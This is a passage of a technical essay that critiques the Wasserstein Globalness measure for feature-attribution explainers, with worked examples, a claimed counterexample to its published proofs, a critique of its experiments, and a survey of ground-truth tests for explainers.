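| Explainer B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | half (1, 0), half (0, 1) |
| Distance between A and B | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance is zero even though the explainers disagree on every input. B is also wrong on every input. For (4, 1), for example, it gives all the importance to feature 2, but removing feature 2 leaves the output at 4. Any score that depends only on the distribution of explanations gives A and B the same value. This includes Wasserstein Globalness, which Hill and colleagues build from this distance.

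A *paired comparison* repairs this. It measures the distance between the two explanations of the same input and averages over the inputs:

paired distance = (1/N) × Σₓ d(E₁(x), E₂(x))

For A and B, it is 1.41. Researchers already use this kind of average to test whether a single explainer is stable. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) explains the same input several times and averages the L1 distance between the first explanation and each of the others. *LEMON* (2021) runs an explainer with two random seeds and takes the expected similarity of the two explanations, measured as their overlap divided by their union. The same calculation works for two different explainers, and the agreement metrics of Krishna and colleagues also compare explanations in pairs.

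Fel and colleagues give another reason to compare only explanations of the same image. Heat maps of two different photographs can highlight the same pixels even though the classifier relies on different objects there, or highlight different pixels because the same object is in a different position.

The paired distance is never smaller than W₁, because matching each input's two explanations is one possible transport plan and W₁ is the smallest average distance over all plans. Both are therefore worth reporting. For the input gradient and SAGE on the two-group model, both distances are 0.71, so the explainers disagree because they produce different explanations. For A and B, the paired distance is 1.41 and W₁ is 0, so they produce the same explanations but assign them to different inputs.

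Pairing requires the same inputs on both sides, so it can't compare last year's applicants with this year's. The evaluator can instead divide the inputs into groups, such as the model's predicted classes or clusters of similar applicants, and compute a Wasserstein distance between the two years' explanations within each group. If B's explanations replaced A's between the two years, the distance within each of the two groups would be 1.41.

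## Measuring how global an explanation method is

A Wasserstein distance compares two sets of explanations. An evaluator can score a single explainer by measuring how far the distribution of its explanations is from a fixed reference. Hill and colleagues use this approach to measure *globalness*, or how alike an explainer's explanations are across a dataset. Globalness is highest when every input gets the same explanation and lowest when the explanations are spread evenly over all possible ones.

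### Should a tie go to the more global explainer?

Several explainers often get similar faithfulness scores on the same model, and Hill and colleagues would then choose the most global one. Faithfulness has to come first because an explainer that ignores the model and always returns the same list has the highest possible globalness.

One problem with this rule is that two methods may tie only because the metric doesn't detect a difference between them. In the two-group example, the input gradient at (4, 1) is (1, 0), and SmoothGrad with σ = 10 returns (0.58, 0.42). Both rank feature 1 first, so they get the same deletion and insertion scores. SmoothGrad's explanations are more alike across the dataset, so the rule favors SmoothGrad, even though it gives 42% of the importance to feature 2, which has no effect on the output near that input.

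The analogy with choosing the simpler of two equally accurate models is also loose. Statisticians prefer a simpler model partly because it is less likely to have fitted noise, so it should predict new data better. A single explanation for everybody has no such advantage if the model treats two groups of applicants differently.

Simplicity also depends on who is reading. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simple function that approximates the model, and argues that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones while staying accurate in the region that matters. Suppose an explanation may contain at most ten rules. If each group of inputs gets its own best ten rules, the average error can't be higher than with one shared set, because each group could still use the shared set. This benefits an applicant, who reads only one explanation. An auditor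 has to read all of them, a burden that globalness measures, and may prefer the shared set.

Some researchers even treat identical explanations as a warning sign. *WeNLEX* (2026), which generates written explanations for a chest X-ray classifier, argues that identical text for different images may reflect correlations in the dataset instead of the classifier's reasoning. One of its metrics therefore measures how much wording the explanations for a diagnosis share, and less overlap is better.

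### Earlier ways to describe reach and complexity

Hill and colleagues present their measure as the first continuous one for globalness, but researchers had already described parts of the idea.

LIME's *bandwidth* sets how quickly the weight of an altered input falls with its distance from the original. A wide bandwidth fits the regression to a larger region, which usually makes the explanations of different inputs more alike. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) similarly defines a local explanation as one that approximates the model within a radius r of one input, and a global explanation as one that does so over the whole region where people use the model. Both describe the region an explanation covers, which doesn't determine how much explanations vary between inputs. For example, the input gradient is computed at a single point, but for a linear model it is the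 same everywhere.

Anchors, a later method from the creators of LIME, explains a prediction with a rule such as "income below 20,000 and a missed payment". It reports the rule's *coverage*, the share of inputs that meet the conditions. Surveys of explanation quality use a similar term, *broadness*, for how generally an explanation applies. Both terms describe a single explanation, so they don't show whether the explainer's other explanations resemble it.

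In research on formal explanations, which come with logical guarantees, "global" has a stricter meaning, because a global reason must hold over an entire domain. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls this criterion extremely strict, but also shows that, for a fixed dataset, an algorithm can efficiently find a global reason close to the smallest possible size, even for a neural network, while the local version of the problem remains hard.

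The complexity of a single explanation is separate from globalness, and the two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. Bhatt and colleagues measure this complexity by the entropy of the features' shares of importance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same measure for language models, and keeps the lists of explanations for an input equally long for a fair comparison. In the two-group example, the gradient's explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an entropy of 0, the minimum, while SAGE's (0.5, 0.5) has the maximum of 0.69. SAGE is therefore more complex than the gradient by entropy, although it is less complex by globalness.

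A more recent measure tests whether the same explanations recur across samples. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) randomly splits the images that show some behaviour into two halves and finds the K most frequent explanations in each. Generalizability@K is the number of explanations that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. With K = 2, the gradient on the two-group model would score 1, the maximum, because both lists would contain (1, 0) and (0, 1). This score shows that a new sample would yield the same set of explanations, but the explanation still differs from one input to another.

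### Six required properties

Hill and colleagues start from six properties that any measure of globalness G should have. In the table, P and Q are explanation distributions, U is the reference distribution, δₑ puts all its weight on one explanation e, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Non-negativity | G(P) ≥ 0 | No score is negative. |
| 2. Continuity | if Pₙ → P, then G(Pₙ) → G(P) | Nearly identical distributions have nearly identical scores. |
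| 3. Convexity | G(λP + (1 − λ)Q) ≤ λG(P) + (1 − λ)G(Q) | A mixture of two distributions is no more global than their average. |
| 4. Fully local minimum | G(P) = 0 exactly when P, after centring, equals U | Only evenly spread explanations score zero. |
| 5. Fully global maximum | for some e, G(δₑ) ≥ G(P) for every P | No explainer scores higher than one that always returns e. |
| 6. Selective invariance | G(φ(P)) = G(P) if φ preserves distances, but not for every other φ | Moving all the explanations without changing the distances between them leaves the score alone. |

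The last property rules out entropy and f-divergences, which ignore the distances between explanations.

### How Wasserstein Globalness works

*Wasserstein Globalness* is the distance between the centred explanation distribution and the reference:

G_p(P) = W_p(P after centring, U)

Attributions, unlike feature selections, need centring, which means subtracting the average explanation from every explanation. The score then doesn't depend on which features are important on average, so an explainer that always returns (1, 0) scores the same as one that always returns (0, 1).

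The reference U depends on the type of explanation. For selections, it is uniform over all subsets of features, including the empty set and the full set. For attributions, it is uniform over a ball of radius k around zero, where k is the length of the longest explanation that any of the compared explainers produces. For rankings, it is uniform over all possible orders.

Hill and colleagues then divide by the score of a fixed explanation, which is supposed to put every result between 0 and 1. The whole procedure has six steps:

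1. Choose a ground distance and a reference distribution.
2. Draw N inputs from the dataset and run the explainer on each.
3. For attributions, subtract the average explanation.
4. Draw a sample from the reference distribution.
5. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the two samples.
6. Divide by the distance that a fixed explanation would have.

They use p = 2 in their experiments and time the calculation with 1,000 explanations and 10,000 reference points. They recommend the sliced distance for attributions.

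### Selecting from two features

With two features there are four possible selections: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The reference gives each a weight of 1/4, and the ground distance is the Hamming distance.

If an explainer always returns (1, 0), its weight has to move distances of 0, 1, 1 and 2 to reach the four points. These distances average 1 and their squares average 1.5, so the numbers to divide by are G₁ = 1 and G₂ = √1.5 ≈ 1.22.

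If it returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, half of the weight can stay and the other half has to move one step, to (0, 0) or (1, 1). G₁ is therefore 0.5, and G₂ is √0.5 = 0.71, which becomes 0.71/1.22 = 0.58 after normalizing.

| Selections returned | Normalized score, p = 1 | Normalized score, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| always (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often | 0.5 | 0.58 |
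| all four equally often | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same score because half of the weight has to move one step in both. Hill and colleagues' measure therefore misses a difference that they say globalness should capture. They use pairs like these to illustrate that two selections one step apart should be more global than two selections two steps apart.

With three features, the measure can reflect distance, which the older measures can't. The next table compares two pairs of selections, each returned equally often.

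| Selections returned | Hamming distance | Entropy | KL divergence from uniform | Total variation from uniform | Normalized globalness, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Swapping the selections (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) turns the first row into the second, which changes the distance between the two selections but not their weights. The score is coarse even with three features, because a pair at distance 2 also scores 0.67.

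Explainers that always select the same number of features may also be unable to match the reference. Suppose an explainer selects one of ten features for each input and selects all ten equally often. Its explanations are as varied as this format allows, but it scores 0.80 with p = 1. Subsets in the reference contain five features on average, and most of the score comes from adding features to reach that size. Comparing an explainer that selects one feature with one that selects five would therefore partly measure how many features each selects.

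### Scoring attributions in the two-group example

For two attributions that occur equally often, the exact score with p = 2 also has a simple formula in terms of r, the distance of each from their average.

1. After centring, the explanations lie at (r, 0) and (−r, 0), up to a rotation that doesn't affect the score.
2. The cheapest plan matches each point of the disc with the nearer explanation, which divides the disc into two equal halves.
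3. The squared distance from a point u = (u₁, u₂) to the nearer explanation is r² − 2r|u₁| + |u|².
4. Over the disc, |u|² averages k²/2 and |u₁| averages 4k/(3π), or about 0.424k.

This gives

G₂² = r² − 8rk/(3π) + k²/2

A fixed explanation has r = 0, so G₂ = 0.707k, and dividing by this number normalizes the score.

Suppose the dataset for max(x₁, x₂) contains the inputs (4, 1) and (1, 4) equally often. The longest explanation in the table has length 1, so k = 1.

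| Explainer | Explanation of (4, 1) | Explanation of (1, 4) | r | Exact score | Sliced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.98) | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 10 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| SAGE, normalized | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient scores 0.89, probably much higher than a reader would expect, given that it gives the two groups completely different answers. The score is high because the disc contains infinitely many possible explanations, and two points match it poorly wherever they lie. With two features, the exact score of such a pair is never below 0.80. The score is therefore not a percentage of anything, and it is meaningful only when compared with other scores on the same scale.

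Moving the two explanations closer together doesn't always raise the score. The formula reaches its minimum at r = 0.424k and rises on both sides. For example, a little smoothing brings the gradient's explanations slightly closer together but lowers the score from 0.89 to 0.88.

The choice of ground distance matters even more. If the evaluator keeps only the top feature, each gradient becomes (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the gradient method scores 0.58. If the evaluator keeps only the ranking, the method returns each of the two possible orders half of the time. This matches the reference exactly, so the method scores 0.

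### The radius depends on the other explainers

Because k comes from the longest explanation in the comparison, adding an explainer can change the scores of the others. Integrated Gradients returns (4, 0) and (0, 4) for the two inputs, so including it raises k to 4. The gradient then scores 0.87 and SmoothGrad with σ = 1 scores 0.88, which reverses their order. Hill and colleagues varied k on a synthetic set of explanations and found that the order of the explainers stayed the same, but in this example it changes. Normalizing each explanation to the same length before the comparison removes the effect of units on k.

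The radius also matters in their one-feature demonstration against entropy, where taking absolute values moved a cluster from −12 to 12 and raised the score from 0.43 to 0.60. They say the reference is uniform from −30 to 30, but an exact calculation with that reference gives 0.61 and 0.75. The published scores fit a radius of about 18.6, which is close to the largest value one would expect in a sample from these clusters, so they probably used the ordinary rule for k.

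The score changes in the same direction with either radius, but that direction isn't guaranteed. Suppose the clusters were single points at −12 and 3, so that k = 12. With one feature, the formula becomes G₂² = r² − rk + k²/3. Taking absolute values reduces r from 7.5 to 4.5, but G₂² is 14.25 in both cases. The normalized score stays at 0.54, so Wasserstein Globalness doesn't detect the change, and neither does entropy.

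### A pair of opposite explanations that scores above the maximum

Wasserstein Globalness does not have all six properties for attributions, although Hill and colleagues state as a theorem that it does. The counterexample here is an original, unpublished calculation, but it uses only the formula above.

Take the model f(x) = |x₁| with two features, and suppose x₁ is positive for half of the inputs and negative for the other half. The input gradient is (1, 0) for the first half and (−1, 0) for the second. The average explanation is (0, 0), so centring changes nothing, and both r and k are 1. The formula gives

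G₂ = √(1 − 8/(3π) + 1/2) = √0.651 = 0.807

A fixed explanation scores only 0.707. After normalizing, the gradient scores 1.14 on a scale that is supposed to end at 1. The gradient therefore counts as more global than SAGE, even though SAGE returns the same list for every input and the gradient gives exactly opposite explanations for the two halves of the dataset.

This breaks property 5, the fully global maximum, and convexity. The gradient's distribution is an equal mixture of "always (1, 0)" and "always (−1, 0)", each of which scores 0.707, so under convexity the mixture should score at most 0.707. Changing p doesn't fix this. With p = 1, the pair scores about 0.75 and a fixed explanation scores 0.67.

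The exact score gets worse with more features. In a ball with 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small image, the opposite pair scores 1.39. Explanations without negative scores can also exceed the limit in 784 dimensions. An explainer that puts all the importance on one pixel for half of the images and on another pixel for the rest scores 1.21.

The sliced distance hides the problem in these examples. It gives the opposite pair a score of 0.92 with two features and 0.85 with 784, both below the score of 1 for a fixed explanation. An evaluator who follows the paper's recommendation may therefore never see a score above 1. But 0.92 is a high score for an explainer that reverses its explanation for half of the data.

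### Where the proofs fail

The proof of convexity has two gaps. It centres P and Q separately, takes the best transport plan for each, and combines these into a plan for the mixture. But the definition requires mixing P and Q before centring, which can give a different result. In the counterexample, centring "always (1, 0)" and "always (−1, 0)" separately moves both to (0, 0), so their mixture is a single point. Mixing them first leaves two points at opposite edges of the disc.

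The proof's other gap is an algebraic step that replaces the p-th root of a weighted average with the weighted average of the p-th roots. For p > 1, the root of the average is usually larger, so the inequality goes in the opposite direction from the one the proof needs.

This second gap also affects selections, where there is no centring. Suppose an explainer returns all four selections equally often on one half of the data and always returns (1, 0) on the other half. Scored separately, the halves would get 0 and 1. Under convexity, the mixture would score at most 0.5. The mixture has a weight of 5/8 on (1, 0) and 1/8 on each of the others, and the optimal plan moves half of the weight by one step. With p = 2, the normalized score is √(0.5/1.5) = 0.58.

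The proof of the fully global maximum relies on convexity, so it has the same problems. It also measures the distance from a fixed explanation to the reference without centring it first. According to the accompanying statement, the top-scoring fixed explanation is the one closest to all the others, but the proof assumes it is the farthest from them.

| Property | Selections, p = 1 | Selections, p = 2 | Attributions |
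|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negativity | holds | holds | holds |
| Continuity | holds | holds | holds if the scores are bounded |
| Convexity | holds | fails | fails |
| Fully local minimum | holds | holds | holds |
| Fully global maximum | holds | holds | fails |
| Selective invariance | holds | holds | holds |

For attributions, a different formula wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the properties conflict. Suppose two explainers' explanations each fill a disc of radius k evenly, with the two discs in different places. Each matches the reference after centring, so property 4 gives both a score of 0. Convexity then requires their mixture to score 0 or less. But the mixture fills two offset discs and doesn't match the reference, so property 4 and non-negativity together require a positive score. No measure can satisfy all three properties for every possible distribution of attributions.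 Requiring every explanation to lie within k of zero before centring would exclude this case, but it would still allow the pair (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

No correction seems to have appeared. Hill and colleagues posted their preprint in November 2024, and their March 2025 revision still contains these proofs. The conference published it in May 2025, and the paper's proceedings page listed no erratum in June 2026.

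### Possible repairs

For selections, an evaluator can easily fix this by using p = 1, or by keeping p = 2 and leaving out the square root. The cost is convex before the root is taken, so all six properties hold. In the last example, the normalized score without the root is 0.33, below the limit of 0.5. *Global sensitivity analysis via optimal transport*, which measures how strongly each input variable influences a model's output, also bases some of its indices on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance.

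For attributions, leaving out the root isn't enough, because 0.651 is still more than 0.5. Leaving out the centring as well restores convexity and the maximum, but then the score of a method that gives every input the same explanation depends on what that explanation is. With the root kept, a fixed explanation of (0, 0) would score 0.707k before normalizing, and one at the edge of the disc would score 1.22k.

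A simpler alternative is the average distance between the explanations of two randomly chosen inputs, where a lower average means higher globalness. *GEAR* (2025) similarly measures the diversity of a set of hypotheses by averaging how much the predictions of each pair differ. In the two-group example, the average distance is 0.71 for the gradient, 0.68 and 0.12 for the two versions of SmoothGrad, and 0 for SAGE, which is the expected order. Wasserstein Globalness scored the two pairs of selections equally, but the average distance is 0.5 for the closer pair and 1 for the other.

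With the Euclidean distance, this measure needs no reference distribution or radius, and a fixed explanation always scores as the most global. But evenly spread explanations no longer always score as the least global. The opposite pair (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has an average distance of 1, while explanations spread evenly over the disc have an average of 0.91. An explainer that gives only two explanations can therefore score as less global than one that gives a different explanation for every input. An evaluator who cares how many distinct explanations a user has to read should measure that number separately.

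## Testing the globalness score

Wasserstein Globalness lacks two of its six required properties for attributions, but it could still be useful if it gives sensible results on real explanations. Hill and colleagues tested it on one synthetic dataset and five real ones. A brief search found no independent replication or later use of the score, so the evidence comes from the paper that introduced it.

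| Dataset | Inputs | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 170 people's answers to 54 questions about their partner | divorce |
| NHANES | 27 features of 3,329 people in a health survey | type 2 diabetes |
| MNIST | 70,000 small grey images | the handwritten digit |
| CIFAR10 | 60,000 small colour photographs | one of 10 kinds of object |
| ImageNet200 | larger colour photographs | one of 200 kinds of object |

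### More smoothing

The simplest experiment varies how strongly an explainer smooths its output. Hill and colleagues applied SmoothGrad's averaging to the input gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, with 500 noisy copies of each input and a σ of 0 (no smoothing), 0.1, 1 or 10. A larger σ averages over a wider neighbourhood, which should make the explanations of different inputs more alike and raise the score.

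The globalness score did rise with σ, and came close to its maximum of 1 at the highest values of σ. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. Hill and colleagues redrew their samples 50 times to estimate it, and the standard error of the score was at most 0.014 in every case except guided backpropagation on NHANES with σ = 10, where it was 0.054.

The score moves in the expected direction. But many other quantities, including the average length of the explanations, also change steadily with smoothing, so a score that measured one of those would pass the same test.

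### More classes

The next experiment varies the inputs instead of the explainer. Hill and colleagues explained 1,000 images, sorted the explanations by class, and computed the score for one class, then two, and so on. Explanations should differ between classes, such as sevens and threes or sailing ships and frogs, so each added class should lower the score.

The score generally fell as the number of classes increased, and a later run on all 1,000 ImageNet classes showed the same pattern. The fall was steepest for explainers, such as the gradient, that already scored low on a single class. SAGE, a global explainer, scored 1 throughout.

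But each added class also adds explanations, and a larger sample lowers the score by itself. Suppose explanations have one feature and come at random from the reference distribution, so their true score is 0. With n explanations and p = 2, the root-mean-square of the normalized score is exactly 1/√n. It is 1 for a single explanation, 0.45 for 5, 0.10 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000.

A thousand images spread evenly over 200 classes is only five per class, so the first points on such a curve could be much too high. The effect is smaller for MNIST, with about 100 images per class. The paper doesn't describe holding the number of explanations fixed. An evaluator could hold it fixed by comparing 100 explanations from one class with 10 from each of ten classes.

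### Small scores look global

Both experiments have a more serious problem, which is that the score depends on the size of the attributions. Take a set of explanations that fills the reference ball evenly and has a score of 0, and multiply every explanation by a number c between 0 and 1. The explanations now fill a smaller ball. The cheapest way to turn the large ball into the small one is to move each point straight towards the centre, from u to cu, which is a fraction 1 − c of its distance from the centre. A fixed explanation has to cover the whole distance, so the normalized score is

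G(c × explanations) = 1 − c

Suppose two explainers give the same explanation of a model, but one reports its scores in dollars and the other in tens of dollars. The first gets a globalness score of 0 and the second gets 0.9.

The published algorithm centres the explanations but doesn't rescale them. Anyone who uses the accompanying code should check whether it normalizes attributions before computing the distance. If it doesn't, smoothing could raise the score either by making explanations more alike or just by making them smaller.

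A small model shows the second effect by itself. Let f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂|, with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) occurring equally often. SmoothGrad averages slopes of +1 and −1, and more of them cancel as the noise gets wider. The reference radius is 1, the length of the longest explanation in the table.

| SmoothGrad | Explanation of (1, 0) | Explanation of (0, 1) | Sliced score | Sliced score after rescaling each explanation to length 1 |
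|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| σ = 1 | (0.68, 0) | (0, 0.68) | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| σ = 10 | (0.08, 0) | (0, 0.08) | 0.94 | 0.69 |

At σ = 10, the explainer looks almost global by its score, although the two inputs still get completely different explanations. Rescaling removes the rise in the score. But in the earlier example, f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), most of the rise is genuine. The sliced score is 0.69 for the plain gradient and 0.88 for SmoothGrad with σ = 10, and rescaling lowers the latter only to 0.83.

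This cancellation can't happen if the software takes absolute values before it averages, and Hill and colleagues use absolute gradients for their saliency maps. But Smoothed Integrated Gradients normally keeps its signs. Absolute gradients can also shrink. Hill and colleagues scaled the features of the real datasets to a standard deviation of 1, so noise with σ = 10 sends most copies far outside the data, where a classifier's output may hardly change.

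### Changing the radius and the ground distance

The paper's checks on its own settings give some evidence about which effect is at work. In one, Hill and colleagues drew two-feature explanations from a normal distribution centred on (0.2, 0.4), cut off at the edges of the unit square, and gradually raised its variance λ. They computed the score with three radii. Changing the radius changed the scores but not the order of the distributions.

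This check can't separate diversity from size. Apart from the cut-off, raising the variance only scales every explanation's distance from the average by the same factor. Quadrupling λ doubles these distances, so the formula above already implies a lower score.

They also computed the score from rankings, using the Kendall tau distance, and then repeated all four versions with SmoothGrad on the Divorce data. The usual rule gave a radius of 0.83 there, and they also tried 1 and 2. A single score is hard to interpret without knowing the radius, because explanations that evenly fill a ball of radius 0.83 would score 0 with a radius of 0.83, 0.17 with a radius of 1 and 0.585 with a radius of 2.

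The ranking version is more informative because it ignores the size of the scores. Hill and colleagues report that the Divorce results were consistent with the synthetic ones. Smoothing therefore seems to make the rankings more alike, which shrinkage can't explain. This is the paper's best evidence that the smoothing result is partly genuine, but it comes from one explainer and 170 people.

### Explainers that tie on faithfulness

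Hill and colleagues propose the score as a tie-breaker, so they also plotted it against three faithfulness metrics: infidelity, *inclusion AUC* and *exclusion AUC*. The two AUC metrics resemble insertion and deletion, but measure how often the model's prediction matches its prediction for the complete input. Higher inclusion AUC and lower exclusion AUC are better.

On MNIST, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, lightly smoothed gradients and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP) all had an inclusion AUC between 98.1 and 98.2. The smoothed gradients were the most global, so Hill and colleagues conclude that a user should choose them from this group.

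The standard errors support calling this a tie for DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They are about 0.2 points for each, twice the 0.1-point range of the scores. The tie is less certain for the smoothed gradients. The text gives their σ as 0.01, which is not among the smoothing strengths listed for the experiment. At 0.1, the nearest value with a reported error, the standard error is 0.58, so a real difference of a point could go unnoticed. Comparing the methods input by input would be a better test.

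The ranking by globalness is also doubtful because the four methods use different units but share one radius, so the method with the smallest numbers has an advantage. The experiment shows that explainers with nearly equal inclusion AUC can have different globalness scores, but not that the explainer with the highest score has the most similar explanations or that a user would be better off with it.

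No level of globalness was best on every dataset. On Divorce, more global explainers such as SAGE generally did better on infidelity and exclusion AUC. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet200, gradients and guided backpropagation with σ = 1 did better, while the gradient and Integrated Gradients without smoothing did relatively poorly. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the data. This is plausible, but each dataset had only one classifier, so the difference could also come from the classifiers.

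The size of the scores may also contribute to the infidelity results. An explanation made entirely of zeros predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the output. An explanation that always predicts three times the actual change has four times that infidelity. An explainer that overstates every effect can therefore both lower its infidelity and raise its globalness by shrinking its scores, without providing new information about which features matter.

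### Jagged Boundary

None of the experiments so far has a known correct value for globalness. Hill and colleagues built *Jagged Boundary*, the synthetic dataset from the earlier comparison of local and global explainers, to provide one. It has two clusters of equal size, each containing two classes. Feature 1 separates the classes in one cluster, and feature 2 separates them in the other.

They then made the boundary between the classes increasingly ragged by giving neighbouring points the same label, and retrained a neural network each time. For 50 random versions of the data, they recorded two results for each explainer:

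- its accuracy, the share of points for which the feature with the largest absolute score was the relevant one
- the difference between its globalness and that of the correct explanations

Integrated Gradients, the most accurate explainer, also had the smallest difference in globalness. Hill and colleagues conclude that explainers whose globalness is similar to that of the data are more accurate.

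The correct explanations here describe the data, but the explainers only have access to a retrained classifier. As the boundary gets more ragged, the correct explanation of the classifier can differ from that of the data. Suppose feature 1 separates the classes in a cluster, but a tooth in the boundary has a horizontal edge. For a point just below that edge, a small change in feature 2 alters the prediction, while a small change in feature 1 doesn't. An explainer that names feature 2 describes the classifier correctly at that point, but its answer counts as an error in the experiment.

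It is also unclear whether the correct value of globalness is low. Hill and colleagues say it is because the clusters are balanced, so the explanations "should be uniformly distributed". But two equally frequent explanations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), match the reference only when treated as rankings, where they score 0. The same pair scores 0.58 when treated as selections, and 0.69 (sliced) or 0.89 (exact) when treated as attributions of length 1.

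The paper doesn't say which setting it used for the correct explanations. Rankings would fit the description best. If it treated them as attributions, it also had to choose a length for them, and a relevant feature has no natural length. A single explainer with large scores could make the radius 4. If the correct explanations had length 1, their sliced score would then be 0.82 instead of 0.69. This would change the measured difference between another explainer and the truth, even if that explainer and the data stayed the same.

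An explainer can have a difference of exactly zero and still be wrong. One that swaps the two clusters' explanations has the correct globalness but an accuracy of 0%. One that picks between the two explanations by coin toss also has the correct globalness, apart from sampling error, but its accuracy is 50%, no better than SAGE's.

An explainer can also be perfectly accurate and have the wrong globalness. The explanations (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) rank the relevant feature first in both clusters, so their accuracy is 100%. Their sliced score with a radius of 1 is 0.86, compared with 0.69 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The link between globalness and accuracy on Jagged Boundary may therefore not hold elsewhere, since it was observed for a few explainers on one dataset designed to contain two groups.

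### A stronger test

Testing the score doesn't require a trained classifier, because the score takes only a set of explanations as input. An evaluator can write the explanations directly and choose how many are distinct. The simplest test uses two features and places one, two, four or eight explanations at equal angles around a circle of radius 1, each with the same number of inputs. The score should fall each time the number of distinct explanations doubles.

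| Number of different explanations | Exact score, p = 2 | Sliced score, p = 2 | Average distance between the explanations of two random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.26 |

These are calculated values for large samples. The exact score fails at the first step, where it rises from 1 to 1.14 instead of falling, because that step involves the pair of opposite explanations from the earlier counterexample. The sliced score passes. The average distance, which should rise, also passes, but it hardly distinguishes four explanations from eight.

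A full test would change one thing at a time:

1. Keep the total number of explanations fixed while varying how many different ones there are, so that sample size can't affect the result.
2. Keep every explanation at length 1 during that comparison. Then multiply one explainer's whole set by 0.1, leave the others alone, and check whether its score changes. A measure of diversity should stay the same.
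3. Compute each score with the exact, Sinkhorn and sliced distances and several random seeds, and check whether all of them put the sets in the same order.
4. Vary the group sizes. A set in which 99% of inputs share an explanation should score as more global than one split in half.
5. Repeat the test with more features, since some of the problems with the exact score get worse as features are added.

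Wasserstein Globalness would fail step 2 unless the evaluator first rescales the attributions. But rescaling also discards real differences in how strongly the features affect the output. An input that barely affects the output would count as much as one that affects it strongly, and explanations made entirely of zeros can't be rescaled. Reporting the average length of each explainer's attributions beside its score would at least show readers when their size might be affecting it.

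To test explainers as well as the score, the evaluator needs a model whose workings are known. One option is to skip training and define a model that returns v_g · x for inputs in group g, where v_g is the direction assigned to that group. The correct input gradient is then v_g for every input in the group, with no variation from retraining. The correct answer can differ for other explainers. For Integrated Gradients, it is each entry of v_g multiplied by that feature's difference from the baseline, which varies within a group. The evaluator therefore has to compute the true globalness separately for each method.

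The evaluator should then report *paired accuracy*, the share of inputs whose own explanation is correct, next to the globalness score. A useful control is to shuffle the correct explanations among the inputs. With four equal groups, shuffling leaves the globalness score unchanged but cuts paired accuracy from 100% to about 25%.

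## Tests in which the correct explanation is known

The proposed test of globalness used a hand-built model whose correct explanations the evaluator could calculate. The same approach can test any explainer. Researchers have obtained correct explanations for such tests in four ways, each of which can fail for a different reason.

| Answer key | What the evaluator knows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
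| A model with a readable formula | how the model computes its output | the formula may not settle how to divide the credit |
| Features planted in synthetic data | which features carry information about the label | the trained model may use only some of them, or others |
| Images with removable parts | how the output changes when a part disappears | removing one part at a time misses parts that act together |
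| Interventions inside a model | how the output changes when an internal quantity changes | the result depends on the size of the change and on which output the evaluator measures |

Planted features give a key to data truth. The other three give a key to model truth.

### Models with a readable formula

The correct explanation is easiest to determine for an additive model such as f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂², in which every feature has its own term. At (1, 3), with zeros as the baseline, feature 1 contributes 2 and feature 2 contributes 9. An explainer that has access only to inputs and outputs should recover those numbers. If the formula also contains x₁x₂, the evaluator also needs a rule for dividing that term's contribution between the two features.

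*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) compares explainers' outputs with known contributions. The explainers' errors grew with the number of features and with the number and degree of interactions. SHAP stayed closest to the correct answer. MAPLE fits local linear models using a tree ensemble, and whether it was more accurate than LIME depended on the distance used. Cosine distance ignores vector length, so (4, 18) is a perfect match for (2, 9), while the Euclidean distance between them is 9.2.

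Missing results distorted the comparison. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the models and LIME for 39%. LIME failed on the more complicated of the large models, and only for that reason seemed to improve as features were added. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing explainers on the models that all of them explained and reporting failures separately.

### A feature that the model needs but the label does not

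Even a two-term formula can leave the correct answer in dispute. Suppose one sensor records a signal s plus noise d, and a second sensor records only the noise:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s

The label is the signal s. Signal and noise are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Feature 2 is therefore unrelated to the label, but the model needs it to cancel the noise. Without it, the best prediction is x₁/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5 instead of 0. This makes feature 2 a suppressor variable.

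If s = 1 and d = 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1.

| Explainer | Scores for features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients from zeros, or interventional SHAP | (3, −2) |
| Observational SHAP | (1.25, −0.25) |
| Pattern method | (1, 0) |

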